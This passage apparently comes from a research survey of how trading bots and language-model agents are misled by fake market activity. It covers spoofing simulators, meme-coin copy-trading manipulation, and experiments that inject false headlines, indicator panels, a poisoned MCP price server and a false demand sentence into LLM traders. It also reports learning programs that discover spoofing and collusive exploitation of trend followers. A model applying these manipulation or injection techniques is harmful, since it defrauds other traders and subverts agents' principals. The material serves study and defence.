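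Intent is even harder to establish when software devises the strategy. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, describe an experiment in which a learning program whose only goal was profit learned to spoof on its own. Spoofing carries inventory risk, because an order meant to be cancelled may be filled and leave the trader holding assets it has bought. Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, found that a market-making program learned to spoof more often when it was more tolerant of this risk.

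### TradeGauntlet

A broker can reject suspicious orders before they reach the market or look for suspicious patterns afterwards. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulator to test both approaches. The simulated market has one asset and one account under test. Background traders quote 10 lots (units of trading) at each of three buy prices and three sell prices, and renew these quotes every second.

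The researchers chose the rules for how imbalance moves prices. In the step version, quotes move two ticks (a tick is the smallest price increment) when imbalance exceeds 0.4. In the linear version, they move one tick with a probability equal to the imbalance, so an imbalance of 0.25 gives a 25% chance. The fitted versions reduce that probability to match the relation between imbalance and price in Nasdaq data from one day in 2012. The probability is about half as large for Microsoft and about a third as large for Intel.

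The main restriction caps the total size of the account's waiting orders on each side, normally at 20 lots, which is twice the background quantity at the best price. This limits the imbalance that one account can create. With 30 background lots on each side, a 60-lot fake order creates an imbalance of 60/120 = 0.5, while a 20-lot order creates an imbalance of 20/80 = 0.25. The threshold in the step version is 0.4, so the cap stops the price from moving. It would not do so if the threshold were 0.2.

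The researchers first tested a scripted spoofer that divided 60 lots into six orders, traded two lots on the other side and cancelled the rest. A limit on individual orders had no effect on it, because each order was small. In the step version, it ended with an average of 22 tick-lots without the cap and −26 with it. (A tick-lot is one tick of price on one lot.)

They then had a search program try 80 spoofing schedules for each combination of price rule and restriction, with a heavy penalty for setting off an alert. The table gives the benefit of the best schedule it found, in tick-lots per session. The benefit is the difference between the trader's final wealth when prices respond to imbalance and when they do not.

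| Price response | No cap | 20-lot cap | 10-lot cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.78 | 6.14 | 3.32 |
| Fitted to Microsoft | 2.84 | 2.68 | 1.37 |
| Fitted to Intel | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.10 |

None of these schedules set off an alert in 100 new sessions. Longer searches found better schedules when there was no cap, worth 5.03 for Microsoft and 3.32 for Intel, but hardly any improvement under the 20-lot cap, so the cap is probably more useful than the table suggests. On recorded price movements, which are rougher than the simulated ones, schedules the program had found without restrictions set off alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 sessions. A new search reduced this to three or four, but in the linear version it also cut the benefit from 9.73 to 2.70.

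Spoofing can have a positive benefit and still lose money. Without the stricter cap, the schedules lost about 16 to 25 tick-lots per session overall because they paid the bid-ask spread on their real trades. A positive benefit also does not show manipulation, since legitimate trading can produce one. A legitimate market maker that left its quotes in place for five minutes gained 10.7 tick-lots from the Microsoft price response, more than any of the spoofing schedules. The 20-lot cap reduced this market maker's volume by 31%.

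A detector flagged all 2,400 sessions that used the schedules found by the search, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a large legitimate market maker. It was trained on examples from the same family of schedules, so its perfect detection rate is weak evidence that it would catch other kinds of spoofing.

These results depend on TradeGauntlet's rules for how fake orders move prices, so the researchers checked those rules in ABIDES, an established simulator in which prices result from trades among over 1,000 simulated agents. Fake orders one tick behind the best price moved the midpoint, but six times as many fake lots had no more effect after one second, and orders five ticks back had almost none. The effect near the best price may have come partly from fake orders absorbing real trades, rather than from agents reading the order book. If real markets behave like this, TradeGauntlet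 exaggerates both how much a spoofer gains from very large orders and how much a cap prevents.

TradeGauntlet tested two language models as traders, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had to buy 40 lots cheaply or act as market makers. Neither set off a spoofing alert. But as a market maker with no restrictions, Sonnet traded with its own waiting orders in 10 of 30 sessions, which adds fake volume even if it is accidental. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30 sessions. Automatically rejecting such orders eliminated it, but the full set of restrictions also reduced Sonnet's market-making trades by about 15%. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design a spoofing schedule that would evade the rules, it refused in all 240 rounds.

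These tests show how language models behave as possible spoofers but not how easily spoofers fool them, because a fixed rule moves the prices and the language models are never the target.

### Liquidity that its supplier can withdraw

An automated pool has no waiting orders to cancel, but its suppliers may be able to withdraw their assets, as the token issuers that Kaiko tracked did. Suppliers receive pool tokens, which are receipts for their share of the pool. *From Viral to Void* (2026) reports that some fraudulent projects first put in hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of established cryptocurrency to look well funded.

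Ignoring fees, an agent can sell 100 tokens for $990 to the earlier pool of 10,000 tokens and $100,000. If the supplier withdraws 99.9% of both assets, 10 tokens and $100 remain. The ratio still implies a price of $10, but the agent would now get only $91 for its 100 tokens. An agent will miss this change if it reads only the quoted price instead of checking the price for its own order size.

Some projects destroy their pool tokens or lock them in a contract to show that they cannot withdraw the liquidity. *How To Cook the Fragmented Rug Pull?* (2025) explains that an issuer can still get much the same result by selling a large supply of his own token into the pool. In the example, an issuer who had kept back 90,000 tokens could sell them for $90,000 without withdrawing the locked liquidity, and the price would fall to ten cents.

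Estimates of how often pools collapse depend on the definition. In a "rug pull", a token's backers take the money and leave. *Catching the Rug* (2026) applies this label if the pool loses 99% of its value or the token goes untraded for over 80% of its life. By this measure, 82% of the tokens in its test data from Raydium, an exchange on Solana, were rug pulls, but the label also covers tokens that people lost interest in. *SolRPDS* (2025) counts a case as confirmed only if the liquidity left and trading stopped, though that can also happen without fraud.

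Unlike a trader who places a spoofed order, someone who supplies liquidity to a pool accepts trades against it until they withdraw it. The depth an agent reads is therefore correct when it buys, but the liquidity may be gone when it wants to sell. To judge that risk, the agent needs to know who holds the pool tokens, whether they can redeem them, and how much of the traded token's supply the issuer still owns.

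## Bots that copy other traders or chase busy tokens

An agent can buy whatever a successful trader buys, or any token whose trading has suddenly picked up, instead of forecasting prices from an order book. Both approaches suit meme coins, which are tokens inspired by internet jokes and trends. Their prices depend almost entirely on how many people want them, so signs of demand matter more than they do for a company's shares.

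Many meme coins start on pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a coin on the Solana blockchain within seconds. Tracking sites such as GMGN rank wallets by their returns or number of trades. A customer picks a wallet to copy, called the leader, and a bot repeats its trades. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this copy trading as the dominant way into the market.

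### A copied trade, step by step

People who buy a new pump.fun coin trade against a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as money comes in. With pump.fun's published starting values, the formula is

(30 + x) × y = 32,190

where x is the amount of SOL, Solana's currency, that buyers have paid in, and y is the number of coins left on the curve, in millions. Before anyone buys, x is 0 and y is 1,073.

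Suppose a leader pays 1 SOL for 34.6 million coins and ten bots copy him with 1 SOL each. The bots get fewer coins, about 25 million each on average, because every purchase raises the price. The leader later sells everything, and the bots sell just after him. The table shows the results, before fees, in three situations.

| Situation | Leader pays | Leader receives | Copiers pay | Copiers receive |
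|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people buy with 20 SOL before the leader sells | 1 | 3.75 | 10 | 17.78 |
| Nobody else buys | 1 | 1.73 | 10 | 9.27 |
| Nobody else buys, and the leader had bought through ten wallets of his own | 10 | 14.71 | 10 | 5.29 |

The curve creates no money, so one person's profit is always another's loss. When other people buy later, the copiers gain at their expense. Those buyers paid 20 SOL for coins that would now sell for 9.47 SOL. When nobody else buys, the leader gains 73% and the copiers lose 7%.

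The copiers do worst, losing 47% of their money, when the leader fakes the early demand. Ten wallets, all belonging to the leader, buy a new coin. The copiers mistake this for wide interest, and the leader sells 268 million coins ahead of them.

The trade also improves the leader's record. If his public wallet bought first and sold first, it turned 1 SOL into 2.55 SOL, a gain of 155% that came from his copiers. A site that ranks wallets by return will place him higher, so more bots may follow him next time. His record is accurate, but it doesn't include his followers' returns.

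A leader with no followers can fabricate a trading record with his own money. If the ten copying wallets in the second situation are also his, his public wallet still gains 73%, while his other wallets lose the same amount. Pump.fun's 1% fee on 22 SOL of trades costs him 0.22 SOL, plus whatever he loses if an outsider intercepts a trade.

Copiers get a lower return than the leader even when the leader is honest. Luo and colleagues call the difference the imitation penalty. If y million coins remain and the leader buys q million, a copier who immediately buys the same number pays y/(y − 2q) times as much as the leader. At launch, 50 million coins would cost the leader 1.47 SOL and the copier 1.62 SOL, or 10% more. The copier also sells after the leader, at a lower price.

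### Bundle, sniper, bump and comment bots

Luo and colleagues collected the full trading records of 6,000 meme coins and looked for several kinds of manipulative bot.

| Bot | What it does | Test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle | Buys through the creator's other wallets in the same block as the launch | Any purchase in that block by a wallet other than the creator's |
| Gradual bundle | Spreads those purchases over many blocks | No automatic test; traders look for unnaturally regular price charts |
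| Sniper | Buys someone else's new coin within about two seconds | Any purchase by a wallet other than the creator's in the next five blocks |
| Bump | Repeatedly buys and sells the same amount | Many reversals with almost no change in holdings |
| Comment | Posts generic enthusiasm about the coin | A language model classifies more than one comment as automated |

Bundle bots exist because pump.fun labels the creator's wallet and shows how much of the coin it holds. Copiers can avoid a coin whose creator owns too much of it, so the creator sends money to new wallets (Sybil accounts) and buys through those. Buying in the same block as the launch is fairly convincing evidence that a wallet is one of these. Solana has no public queue of pending transactions and produces a block about every 0.4 seconds, so an outsider would have little chance of noticing the launch and buying in time.

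The sniper test is weaker evidence of manipulation because a purchase within two seconds, though almost certainly automated, may only show that the buyer is fast. The buyer profits from copiers if they mistake this speed for knowledge.

Bump bots trade a coin repeatedly to get its name on pump.fun's front page, where it appears each time someone trades it. This is wash trading for visibility, and a thousand trades of 0.01 SOL would cost about 0.1 SOL in pump.fun fees. An agent that buys whatever appears on the front page is an obvious target. One study looked for bump bots by dividing a wallet's number of reversals by one plus the change in its holdings, and flagged scores of 50 or more. The change is counted in single coins, so a wallet with 100 reversals passes as normal if it ends up with two more coins than it started with, out of a supply of roughly a billion. The study may therefore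 have missed many bump bots.

Bundle bots appeared in about a quarter of the coins, and sniper bots were widespread. Coins with either kind peaked at similar prices to other coins and lasted about as long. The researchers infer that these bots mainly shift profits from slow traders to fast ones. Coins with bump or comment bots rose further and lasted longer. The bots may not have caused this, since a coin that survives longer has more time to collect comments and repeated trades.

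### A multi-agent system for choosing whom to copy

The same researchers built a system to decide whether to copy a wallet's first purchase of a coin. Its three agents all use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One examines the wallet's past returns and experience. Another examines the coin, including its price chart, its comments and any signs of the bots described above. The third considers timing, such as the coin's age and the size of the purchase. Their prompts contain worked examples of how to reason about such data. Each agent answers true or false, and the system takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the model assigned to "true".

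Luo and colleagues tested the system on past data, and it placed no real orders. They sorted the data by time and used the first 70% for training, the next 15% for tuning, and the rest for testing. They compared the system with a linear model (LASSO), a decision-tree model (XGBoost), a neural network, and the same agents without the worked examples.

XGBoost was best at ranking profitable wallets above unprofitable ones. The agent system was close behind, ranking such pairs correctly about 72% of the time, and it did better on returns. The wallets it chose earned an average of 14% per coin, and a copier would have earned 3%. None of the other methods gave copiers a positive return.

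The copier gained 3% with all its agents, lost 6% without the coin agent, lost 7% without the wallet agent, and gained 1% without the timing agent. Information about the coin therefore seems to matter, but the coin agent read charts and comments as well as the bot warnings, so the experiment does not show how much detecting bots helped.

The 3% is also optimistic, because the formula for the copier's return assumes that a single copier trades immediately after the leader, with no rival bots in between. The trades had also already happened, so the manipulators could not adapt to the system. One of the coin agent's worked examples approves a coin with both bump and comment bots, and treats the bumping as weak evidence in the coin's favor. An attacker who knew this could hire a bump bot to make his coin look better to the agent.

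### Signs of manipulation among coins that rose

In *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, Mongardini and Mei (2025) studied manipulation of 34,988 meme coins, mostly on BNB Smart Chain, Solana, Ethereum and Base. They collected the coins in October 2024 and followed their prices for three months. In that time 707 coins, or 2%, more than doubled in price, and 82.6% of those (about 584) showed signs of artificial growth.

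The signs included wash trading and what the researchers call liquidity pool-based price inflation, in which small purchases sharply raise the price of a coin with little money in its pool. In a pool with 10 tokens and $100, spending another $100 raises the price from $10 to $40. In a pool with 10,000 tokens and $100,000, the same purchase raises it by only 0.2%. An agent that buys the day's biggest gainers would react to the first purchase and ignore the second. Mongardini and Mei also list concentrated ownership, but this is weaker evidence because a coin can have a few large owners without any fake trading.

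Among high-return coins later used to take investors' money through a rug pull or a "pump and dump", in which organizers push up the price and then sell, 62.9% had earlier shown wash trading or price inflation. The share was 86.67% among coins that aggregators had removed from their listings. Mongardini and Mei conclude that creators used fake growth to qualify for a listing and then sold to the buyers the listing attracted.

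The 62.9% does not give the reverse figure, the share of wash-traded coins that later collapse, which would be more useful to an agent that has just noticed wash trading. These results also describe coins rather than their buyers, so they don't show whether copying bots lost money or, if they did, whether manipulation was the reason.

### Whether following early buyers pays

*Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (Gafarov, 2026) directly tested the follower's side of copy trading. The data cover every pump.fun launch over 88 hours in late September 2026, including 200,443 coins and nearly 16 million trades. Gafarov looked for wallets that repeatedly bought the same coins early, got money from the same source or otherwise acted together. He found 23,710 groups, although 43% contained only one wallet, usually belonging to someone who repeatedly created coins.

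A simulated bot then spent 0.05 SOL whenever it recognized a group's activity in a new coin. It could not buy in the first four seconds, and its orders took another one to five seconds to go through. Gafarov used the first 70% of signals to choose the rules for selling, then tested those rules on the remaining 30%. The bot lost money in all 32 versions of the test. It lost an average of 4% to 7% per trade with the fees in the data and a small allowance for slippage (getting a worse price than expected), and 8% to 11% with more cautious assumptions.

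Coins bought by a large group with no link to the creator attracted at least 20 SOL about 44% of the time, compared with 7.7% for all coins. But by the time the bot could recognize the group, the group's purchases had already raised the price. With a one-second delay and the cautious cost assumptions, following groups of buyers lost 7.8% per trade, about the same as the 7.9% lost by buying coins at random.

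If a bot that follows the groups does no worse than one that picks coins at random, its losses are not evidence that the groups deceived it. Gafarov does not label any group manipulative, and some may just be unrelated fast bots with similar rules.

The study also includes a bot that chases busy tokens. It bought any coin that attracted 10 SOL within two minutes of launch, and sold after a 50% gain, a 20% loss or one minute. Gafarov added its costs one at a time:

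| Costs included | Average return per trade |
|---|---|
| None | +5.4% |
| Fees of at least 2% | +3.7% |
| The same fees, plus 1.5% slippage on each side | +0.6% |
| The same fees and slippage, plus a one-second delay | −9.9% |

Delay did far more damage than fees. Even without costs, the median trade lost 22%, but a minority of large gains made the average positive. A developer who tested such a bot on past prices and ignored the delay would think it profitable.

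In the test of group signals, waiting five seconds instead of one lowered returns by 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points. A similar delay would wipe out nearly all of the 3% that copiers earned in Luo and colleagues' test, though the two tests used different kinds of signal.

Gafarov also compared how much money buyers put into coins with how much they took out. In coins with at least two known group members among the early buyers, the members together withdrew 0.21 SOL more per coin than they had put in. People who bought after the first minute withdrew 2.34 SOL less than they had put in. Some of them still held coins, but selling these would have recovered little. The members' gain was under a tenth of the late buyers' shortfall, and Gafarov says most of the rest went to other early buyers, creators and fees. The data do not show which late buyers were bots or whether anyone had misled them.

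A second study, *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins* (Gafarov, 2026), seems at first to reach the opposite conclusion. It followed teams of coin creators, identified by payments between wallets, in ten separate periods from April 2024 to September 2026. Two of the periods had no qualifying team. In each of the other eight, an account that started with 1 SOL ended with between 1.10 and 11.32 SOL.

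These accounts relied on hindsight. Gafarov chose the teams after seeing how their coins had performed, and let each team's followers sell at the level that had worked best for that team. Much of the money was also unrealized. In the period that ended with 1.10 SOL, 1.01 SOL was the estimated value of unsold coins. Cash alone exceeded the original 1 SOL in only five periods.

Gafarov then asked when a follower could have recognized each of the 19 teams from coins that had already finished their first hour. For nine teams, this was possible only after their last launch, too late to follow them. The accounts for the other ten teams ended above 1 SOL, and seven of those held more than 1 SOL in cash. The test still used payment links from the whole period, including some a follower could not yet have seen, and Gafarov does not present any of the gains as executable profits. A leader's past success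 may therefore be real but of no use to a bot that has to identify the leader in time.

### Wash trading as a warning of collapse

An agent might treat fake activity as a reason to avoid a token. In *Early Rug Pull Warning for BSC Meme Tokens* (March 2026), Cao, Jiao and colleagues tried to predict collapses from wash-trading patterns on BNB Smart Chain. They considered accounts trading with themselves, in pairs and in loops. They calculated 12 measures from the transfer records, including bursts of trading, the share of activity from the ten busiest addresses, and how often transfers repeated the same route between two addresses. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, turned these measures into a warning score.

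Of the cases the model flagged, 93% were in the high-risk class, and it flagged 62% of all high-risk cases. The median warning came about an hour before the estimated time of collapse, which would be plenty of time for an automated seller to act if buyers remained.

The evidence is thin, however, because the data covered only seven tokens. The published scores correspond to 40 test cases: 13 correct warnings, one false alarm, eight missed cases and 18 cases correctly not flagged. Some of these cases must share a token, so the model may have learned to recognize particular tokens. Cao and colleagues also counted cases of unknown risk as safe. For cases with few transfers, they took the last recorded transfer as the time of collapse, although trading can stop for other reasons.

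It is also unclear how much the warnings depended on wash trading. Cao and colleagues interpret repeated routes as possible wash loops, but most of the other measures describe ordinary features of trading, such as the number and average size of transfers. They recommend using the model to choose which tokens a person should examine, not to make automatic decisions.

### Bots lured by pending transactions

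Some bots scan Ethereum's queue of pending transactions for large purchases. They buy the coin just before the purchase goes through and sell it just after, which traders call a sandwich. Because these bots act on a pending purchase as a signal of activity, someone can place one as bait.

Prosecutors allege that two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, did this in April 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice charged them with wire fraud and conspiracy, alleging that they studied their victims' trading behavior and took about $25 million in about 12 seconds (*Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, 2024).

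According to CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024), the indictment described 16 validators (computers that propose and check new blocks) and three targeted traders who ran bots. The brothers allegedly used bait transactions to learn how the bots traded. Protos' *US indicts Ethereum validators for exploiting MEV trader* explains that they waited until one of their validators was about to propose a block before setting the trap.

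They then sent at least eight bait transactions. The bots responded with bundles, each containing the bot's purchase, the bait and the bot's sale, which all had to go through in that order or not at all. Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots* reports, citing the indictment, that in these bundles the bots spent about $25 million in stablecoins on coins that were hard to resell.

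Up to this point the bots were safe. A relay, an intermediary between the firms that assemble blocks and the validators, was supposed to hide the bundles until the validator had committed to the block. A bug in the MEV-Boost software let the brothers see the bundles early by sending a false signature. They replaced the bait with transactions that sold the same illiquid coins to the bots, and the bots' own sales then failed.

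The entire $25 million loss therefore depended on the software flaw, which developers have since patched. Without the flaw, the bots would probably have completed their sandwiches and profited at the brothers' expense. But the bait determined which bots were exposed and how much money they committed. This is the only case in this section in which identified trading bots lost real money after reacting to a staged signal.

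A jury deadlocked in the brothers' trial in 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both on 16 November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). She found no evidence of the material misrepresentation that wire fraud requires. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the false data in the block header did not affect how the relay behaved.

Clarke also held that the bait transactions contained no misrepresentation and "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". By contrast, a statute specifically bans spoofing in US futures markets. She did not decide whether the brothers had acted morally or broken some other law, but the ruling suggests that bot owners cannot count on wire-fraud law to protect them from bait trades on a public blockchain.

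## Experiments on language-model and learning traders

Blockchains and court records show how simple trading bots have behaved, but most evidence about language-model traders comes from experiments. These experiments usually change what an agent reads without changing the market itself. Researchers add a false headline to the agent's news or alter the prices a tool returns, then check whether the agent's decisions change.

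Researchers do not yet seem to have published a direct test of fabricated activity on language-model traders. Such a test would place wash trades or spoof orders in a market where these agents trade, then compare their decisions with and without the fakes. Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* reviews earlier attacks on trading agents, none of which works this way. Some simulations include a manipulator whose trades move prices, but the traders who respond are not language models.

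### Fabricated news and indicators

Wang and Saxena gave their agent real data on 15 US stocks and told it to follow trends. They recorded its decision on each stock, added a false item to the news and ran the agent again. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers also reran the agent 150 times with no attack, and its decision never changed. The whole study covers about 10,000 decisions.

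The 62% success rate for fabricated information is an average over 25 messages of five kinds. Each message had ten trials on every stock.

| Kind of message | What it contains | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | A concrete event, such as a chief executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Fake indicator panel | Invented readings of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Agreeing sources | One conclusion, attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
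| Selected evidence | A few indicators, with an instruction to use only those | 52.5% |
| Sentiment | A vague claim that opinion has turned | 50.7% |

A quarter of the prompt injections tried to misuse tools, which this agent did not have. Excluding these injections raises the average success rate for prompt injection from 14% to 16%.

Two false claims worked on all 15 stocks in every trial: that the chief executive had been arrested, and that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. But when Wang and Saxena removed either the source (such as "federal investigators") or the urgency (such as "BREAKING") from the arrest message, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. They tested these versions on one stock, with five trials each, so the result shows that such cues can be decisive, not that they always are. It is also unclear what the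 equivalent would be for a volume figure, which has no wording to change.

The fake indicator panel is the closest of the five to fabricated market activity. One example reads "RSI=18, MACD bullish crossover, ADX strengthening". The relative strength index (RSI) compares recent price gains with recent losses on a scale from 0 to 100, and many traders take a reading as low as 18 as a sign that a stock has fallen too far. The other two indicators describe the direction and strength of a trend. The panel changed 91% of decisions on the ten stocks the agent had planned not to trade, but 12% on the five stocks it was about to buy.

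Wang and Saxena argue that a fake panel can create a trade where the agent planned none, but cannot overturn a purchase that the real indicators support. A simpler explanation may be that the panel looks bullish, so an agent that was already about to buy and believes the panel will still buy, which the study counts as a failed attack. The 12% figure is therefore weak evidence that such an agent is harder to fool, and an attacker who wanted to sell it shares would get the sale whether or not it believed the panel.

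Wang and Saxena also tested false reports of 22 kinds of event. A false report of unusual activity in call options, contracts that gain value when a stock rises, changed 73% of decisions. Robinhood customers can buy a feed of real alerts about such activity for their agents. An attacker could make such a report true by trading the options with himself, but the experiment does not show how an agent would respond to the resulting market data.

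The researchers then ran the agent through two months of past prices for six stocks, with $20,000 of buying power. Each false bullish message led it to place orders for about $16,000. On average, these messages left the agent $1,309 ahead of an unattacked one, largely because one stock rose sharply, while bearish messages cost it $309. In a real market, the attacker could profit by selling to the agent at an inflated price. The test leaves this out because its historical prices do not react to orders.

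### Results by model and arrangement

Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest messages on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks. Two of the five were false facts.

| Model | All five messages | False facts | Fake panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 43% | 60% |

GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, was more resistant to false facts but less so to the fake panel. Each panel figure comes from only 15 runs. The check for random changes covered only GPT-4o-mini, so some of GPT-5's changes may have been random.

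In these tests, the false item came last and had a label marking it as adversarial. Another version placed it first among the headlines, with no label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the item was labeled, but did so in 46% of trials when it wasn't. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 34% to 60%, while GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed at around 70% in both versions. Since real wash trades have no such label, a test that labels the false data can make a model look much safer than it would be in use.

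Dividing the work among several agents helped in some arrangements. This comparison used eight stocks and one message of each kind.

| Arrangement | All messages | Fake panel |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 88% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% | 28% |
| Three analysts, then aggregator, then trader | 9% | 3% |
| Three analysts who debate, then trader | 74% | 78% |

The aggregator compared the false story with the other analysts' assessments and the real indicators, and gave the trader a more cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts repeated the false story to one another until they seemed to agree on it.

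The aggregator, like GPT-4o with the fake panel, could check the false item against true information. Fabricated trades might remove this advantage, because trades that change the volume and the last price also change the indicators computed from them. An analyst reading those indicators would then support the false story instead of contradicting it. Nobody has tested whether the 9% figure would still hold in that case.

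### Falsified news and prices in TradeTrap

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tracked whole portfolios instead of single decisions. Each agent began with $5,000 and traded about 100 large Nasdaq stocks on recorded data for one October. An "adaptive" agent chose its tools as it went, while a "procedural" agent followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution.

In one attack, the researchers left prices alone but replaced news and social media posts with invented crises and breakthroughs.

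| Agent | Return | Largest fall from a peak | Most held in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no added news | 7.8% | 2.3% | 39% |
| Adaptive, real news | 11.6% | 4.7% | 80% |
| Adaptive, fake news | 5.3% | 4.9% | 77% |
| Procedural, fake news | 5.8% | 1.0% | 19% |

Fake news cost the adaptive agent about $320, more than half of the return it had made with real news. The agent had already put most of its money into one stock with real news, so fake news did not cause that concentration. The procedural agent took much less risk, and Yan and colleagues believe its fixed stages limited the damage. But they compared it with the adaptive agent's normal results, so the test does not isolate the effect of fake news on the procedural agent.

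A second attack falsified market data. The adaptive agent got prices and social media posts through MCP, the same protocol that connects outside agents to Robinhood. The researchers replaced the server with their own, which worked normally until a chosen date and then returned false prices and matching false posts. In one scenario, the server reported a crash on 22 October and a quick recovery, neither of which had happened. The agent bought heavily during the reported crash, then sold everything on 23 October to lock in its supposed gains.

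This study shows an agent trading on invented prices, which the fake-news tests do not. But the attacker had to control the agent's data source, and the agent could have detected the false prices by checking another source. That check would not work against staged trades. The study also covers only one month and ignores fees and slippage, so its exact returns mean little.

### False demand signals for pricing agents

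Sellers can also use agents to set prices. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated a market in which two or three firms sold similar products that cost $1.00 each to make. Over 300 rounds, a language model set each firm's price after seeing recent prices and that firm's profits. The attacker was a rival who could edit the market information one firm's agent received but could not give the agent instructions.

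The most damaging edit was a single sentence: "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand." This was false, because demand never changed. Lee and Park measured the effect with an index of the firms' average profit:

Δ = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>)

Here π is the actual profit, π<sub>N</sub> is the profit under ordinary competition, and π<sub>M</sub> is the profit if the firms set prices jointly, like a monopoly. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. With two firms and these costs, it is about −1.95 when they make no profit.

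| Model | Normal | With the sentence | Sentence filtered out | Sentence kept, price limits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 0.08 | −1.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | 0.61 | −1.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 0.59 | −1.09 |

The sentence eliminated nearly all profit in the markets run by the two OpenAI models. Some smaller models did worse. The score for Google's Gemma-9B fell to −3.84, which is what two firms would get by selling their $1.00 products for less than 60 cents. Larger models were not consistently safer. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, the second smallest reacted most. Neutral sentences in the same place had much weaker effects, so the agents were responding mainly to the sentence's claim about demand.

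The damage spread to firms whose information was intact. In markets with two firms, the other firm's price moved 83% to 99% as much as the target's. Its agent never saw the false sentence, but it responded to the target's lower price, which was real.

The filter deletes any line labelled as a market signal, so it would also remove honest warnings. In a real market, a comment about demand could be useful, and an agent that always ignored such comments would make other mistakes. The price limits, which included a ban on selling below cost, helped the OpenAI models only a little and made Haiku's result worse. Lee and Park did not test whether fake sales figures would have the same effect as a sentence.

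### Programs that learn to exploit trend followers

In other simulations, a manipulator does trade, and its trades move the price. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes research with Winston Dou and Yan Ji on trading programs that teach themselves by trial and error. The programs use Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much profit to expect from each action in each state of the market. In the standard version, a program updates the table after every trade:

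Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state of the market, a is the action, r is the profit it brought, and s′ is the state that followed. The last term is the value of the best action a′ in that new state. The constant α is the weight on new experience, and γ is the weight on future profit. The simplest programs only react to past results. The researchers gave other programs the ability to plan, so they could anticipate how a trade would affect the market later.

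Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $105. The planning programs buy until its price reaches $108. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, pushing the price to $112, and the programs sell to them before it falls to $105. The programs' purchases are real, but they mislead anyone who treats a rising price as evidence of value.

Several programs have to cooperate for this to work, and *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles. Once the price is far too high, each program does best by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the programs have little means of punishing one that stopped cooperating. The programs overcame both obstacles without communicating, by learning rules that depend on the price crossing certain thresholds. They settled on this behavior when trend following was strong, so agents that follow trends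 help create the conditions in which they are exploited.

Other simulations have also produced manipulators. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* cites 2020 work by Mizuta in which a program that evolves strategies found a pump and dump against trend followers. Manipulation may not require strong herding, however. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) reports that a trained manipulator made average profits of 41% to 52% at three levels of herding, with no clear trend across the levels.

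The victims in these markets are simulated investors. The results show that a program can discover how to profit from trend followers, but they don't show how readily a language model would follow the trend.

A study that seems to put manipulators and followers together in fact keeps them apart. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of program on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Each program could be fully invested, half invested or out of the market. The "manipulator" earned a bonus for changing its position often. The "herd-follower" earned a bonus of

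κ × sign(momentum) × (e − 0.5)

where e is the invested fraction and κ sets the size of the bonus. This rewards it for being fully invested when prices have been rising and for staying out when they have been falling. Herd-followers had the most frequent periods of heavy losses, while manipulators had the fewest but longest. But each program trained alone on recorded prices that its trades could not change, so the manipulator never manipulated anyone.

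The study's Yahoo Finance feed reported zero volume in about half of all hours, even though prices moved in those hours. Aldridge and colleagues judged the volume figures unreliable and did not use them. An agent that trusted the feed would have received false activity signals without any attacker.

### How one false signal becomes real volume

Many agents may read the same feed, so fake activity can trigger real trades. Suppose 200 agents watch a token that normally trades 50,000 units a day and has 1,000 units on sale within 1% of the current price. Each agent will buy 100 units if daily volume triples. When a wash trader fabricates another 100,000 units of volume, the agents buy 20,000 units in total, and the price rises sharply.

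These purchases come from 200 separate owners who each wanted the token, so they are not wash trades. An agent that removed every wash trade from its data would still see 20,000 extra units of volume, 200 new buyers and a rising price. If each unit bought leads other agents to buy k more, total purchases reach 20,000/(1 − k), which is 40,000 units when k is 0.5. If k is 1 or more, buying continues until the agents run out of money or decide to stop.

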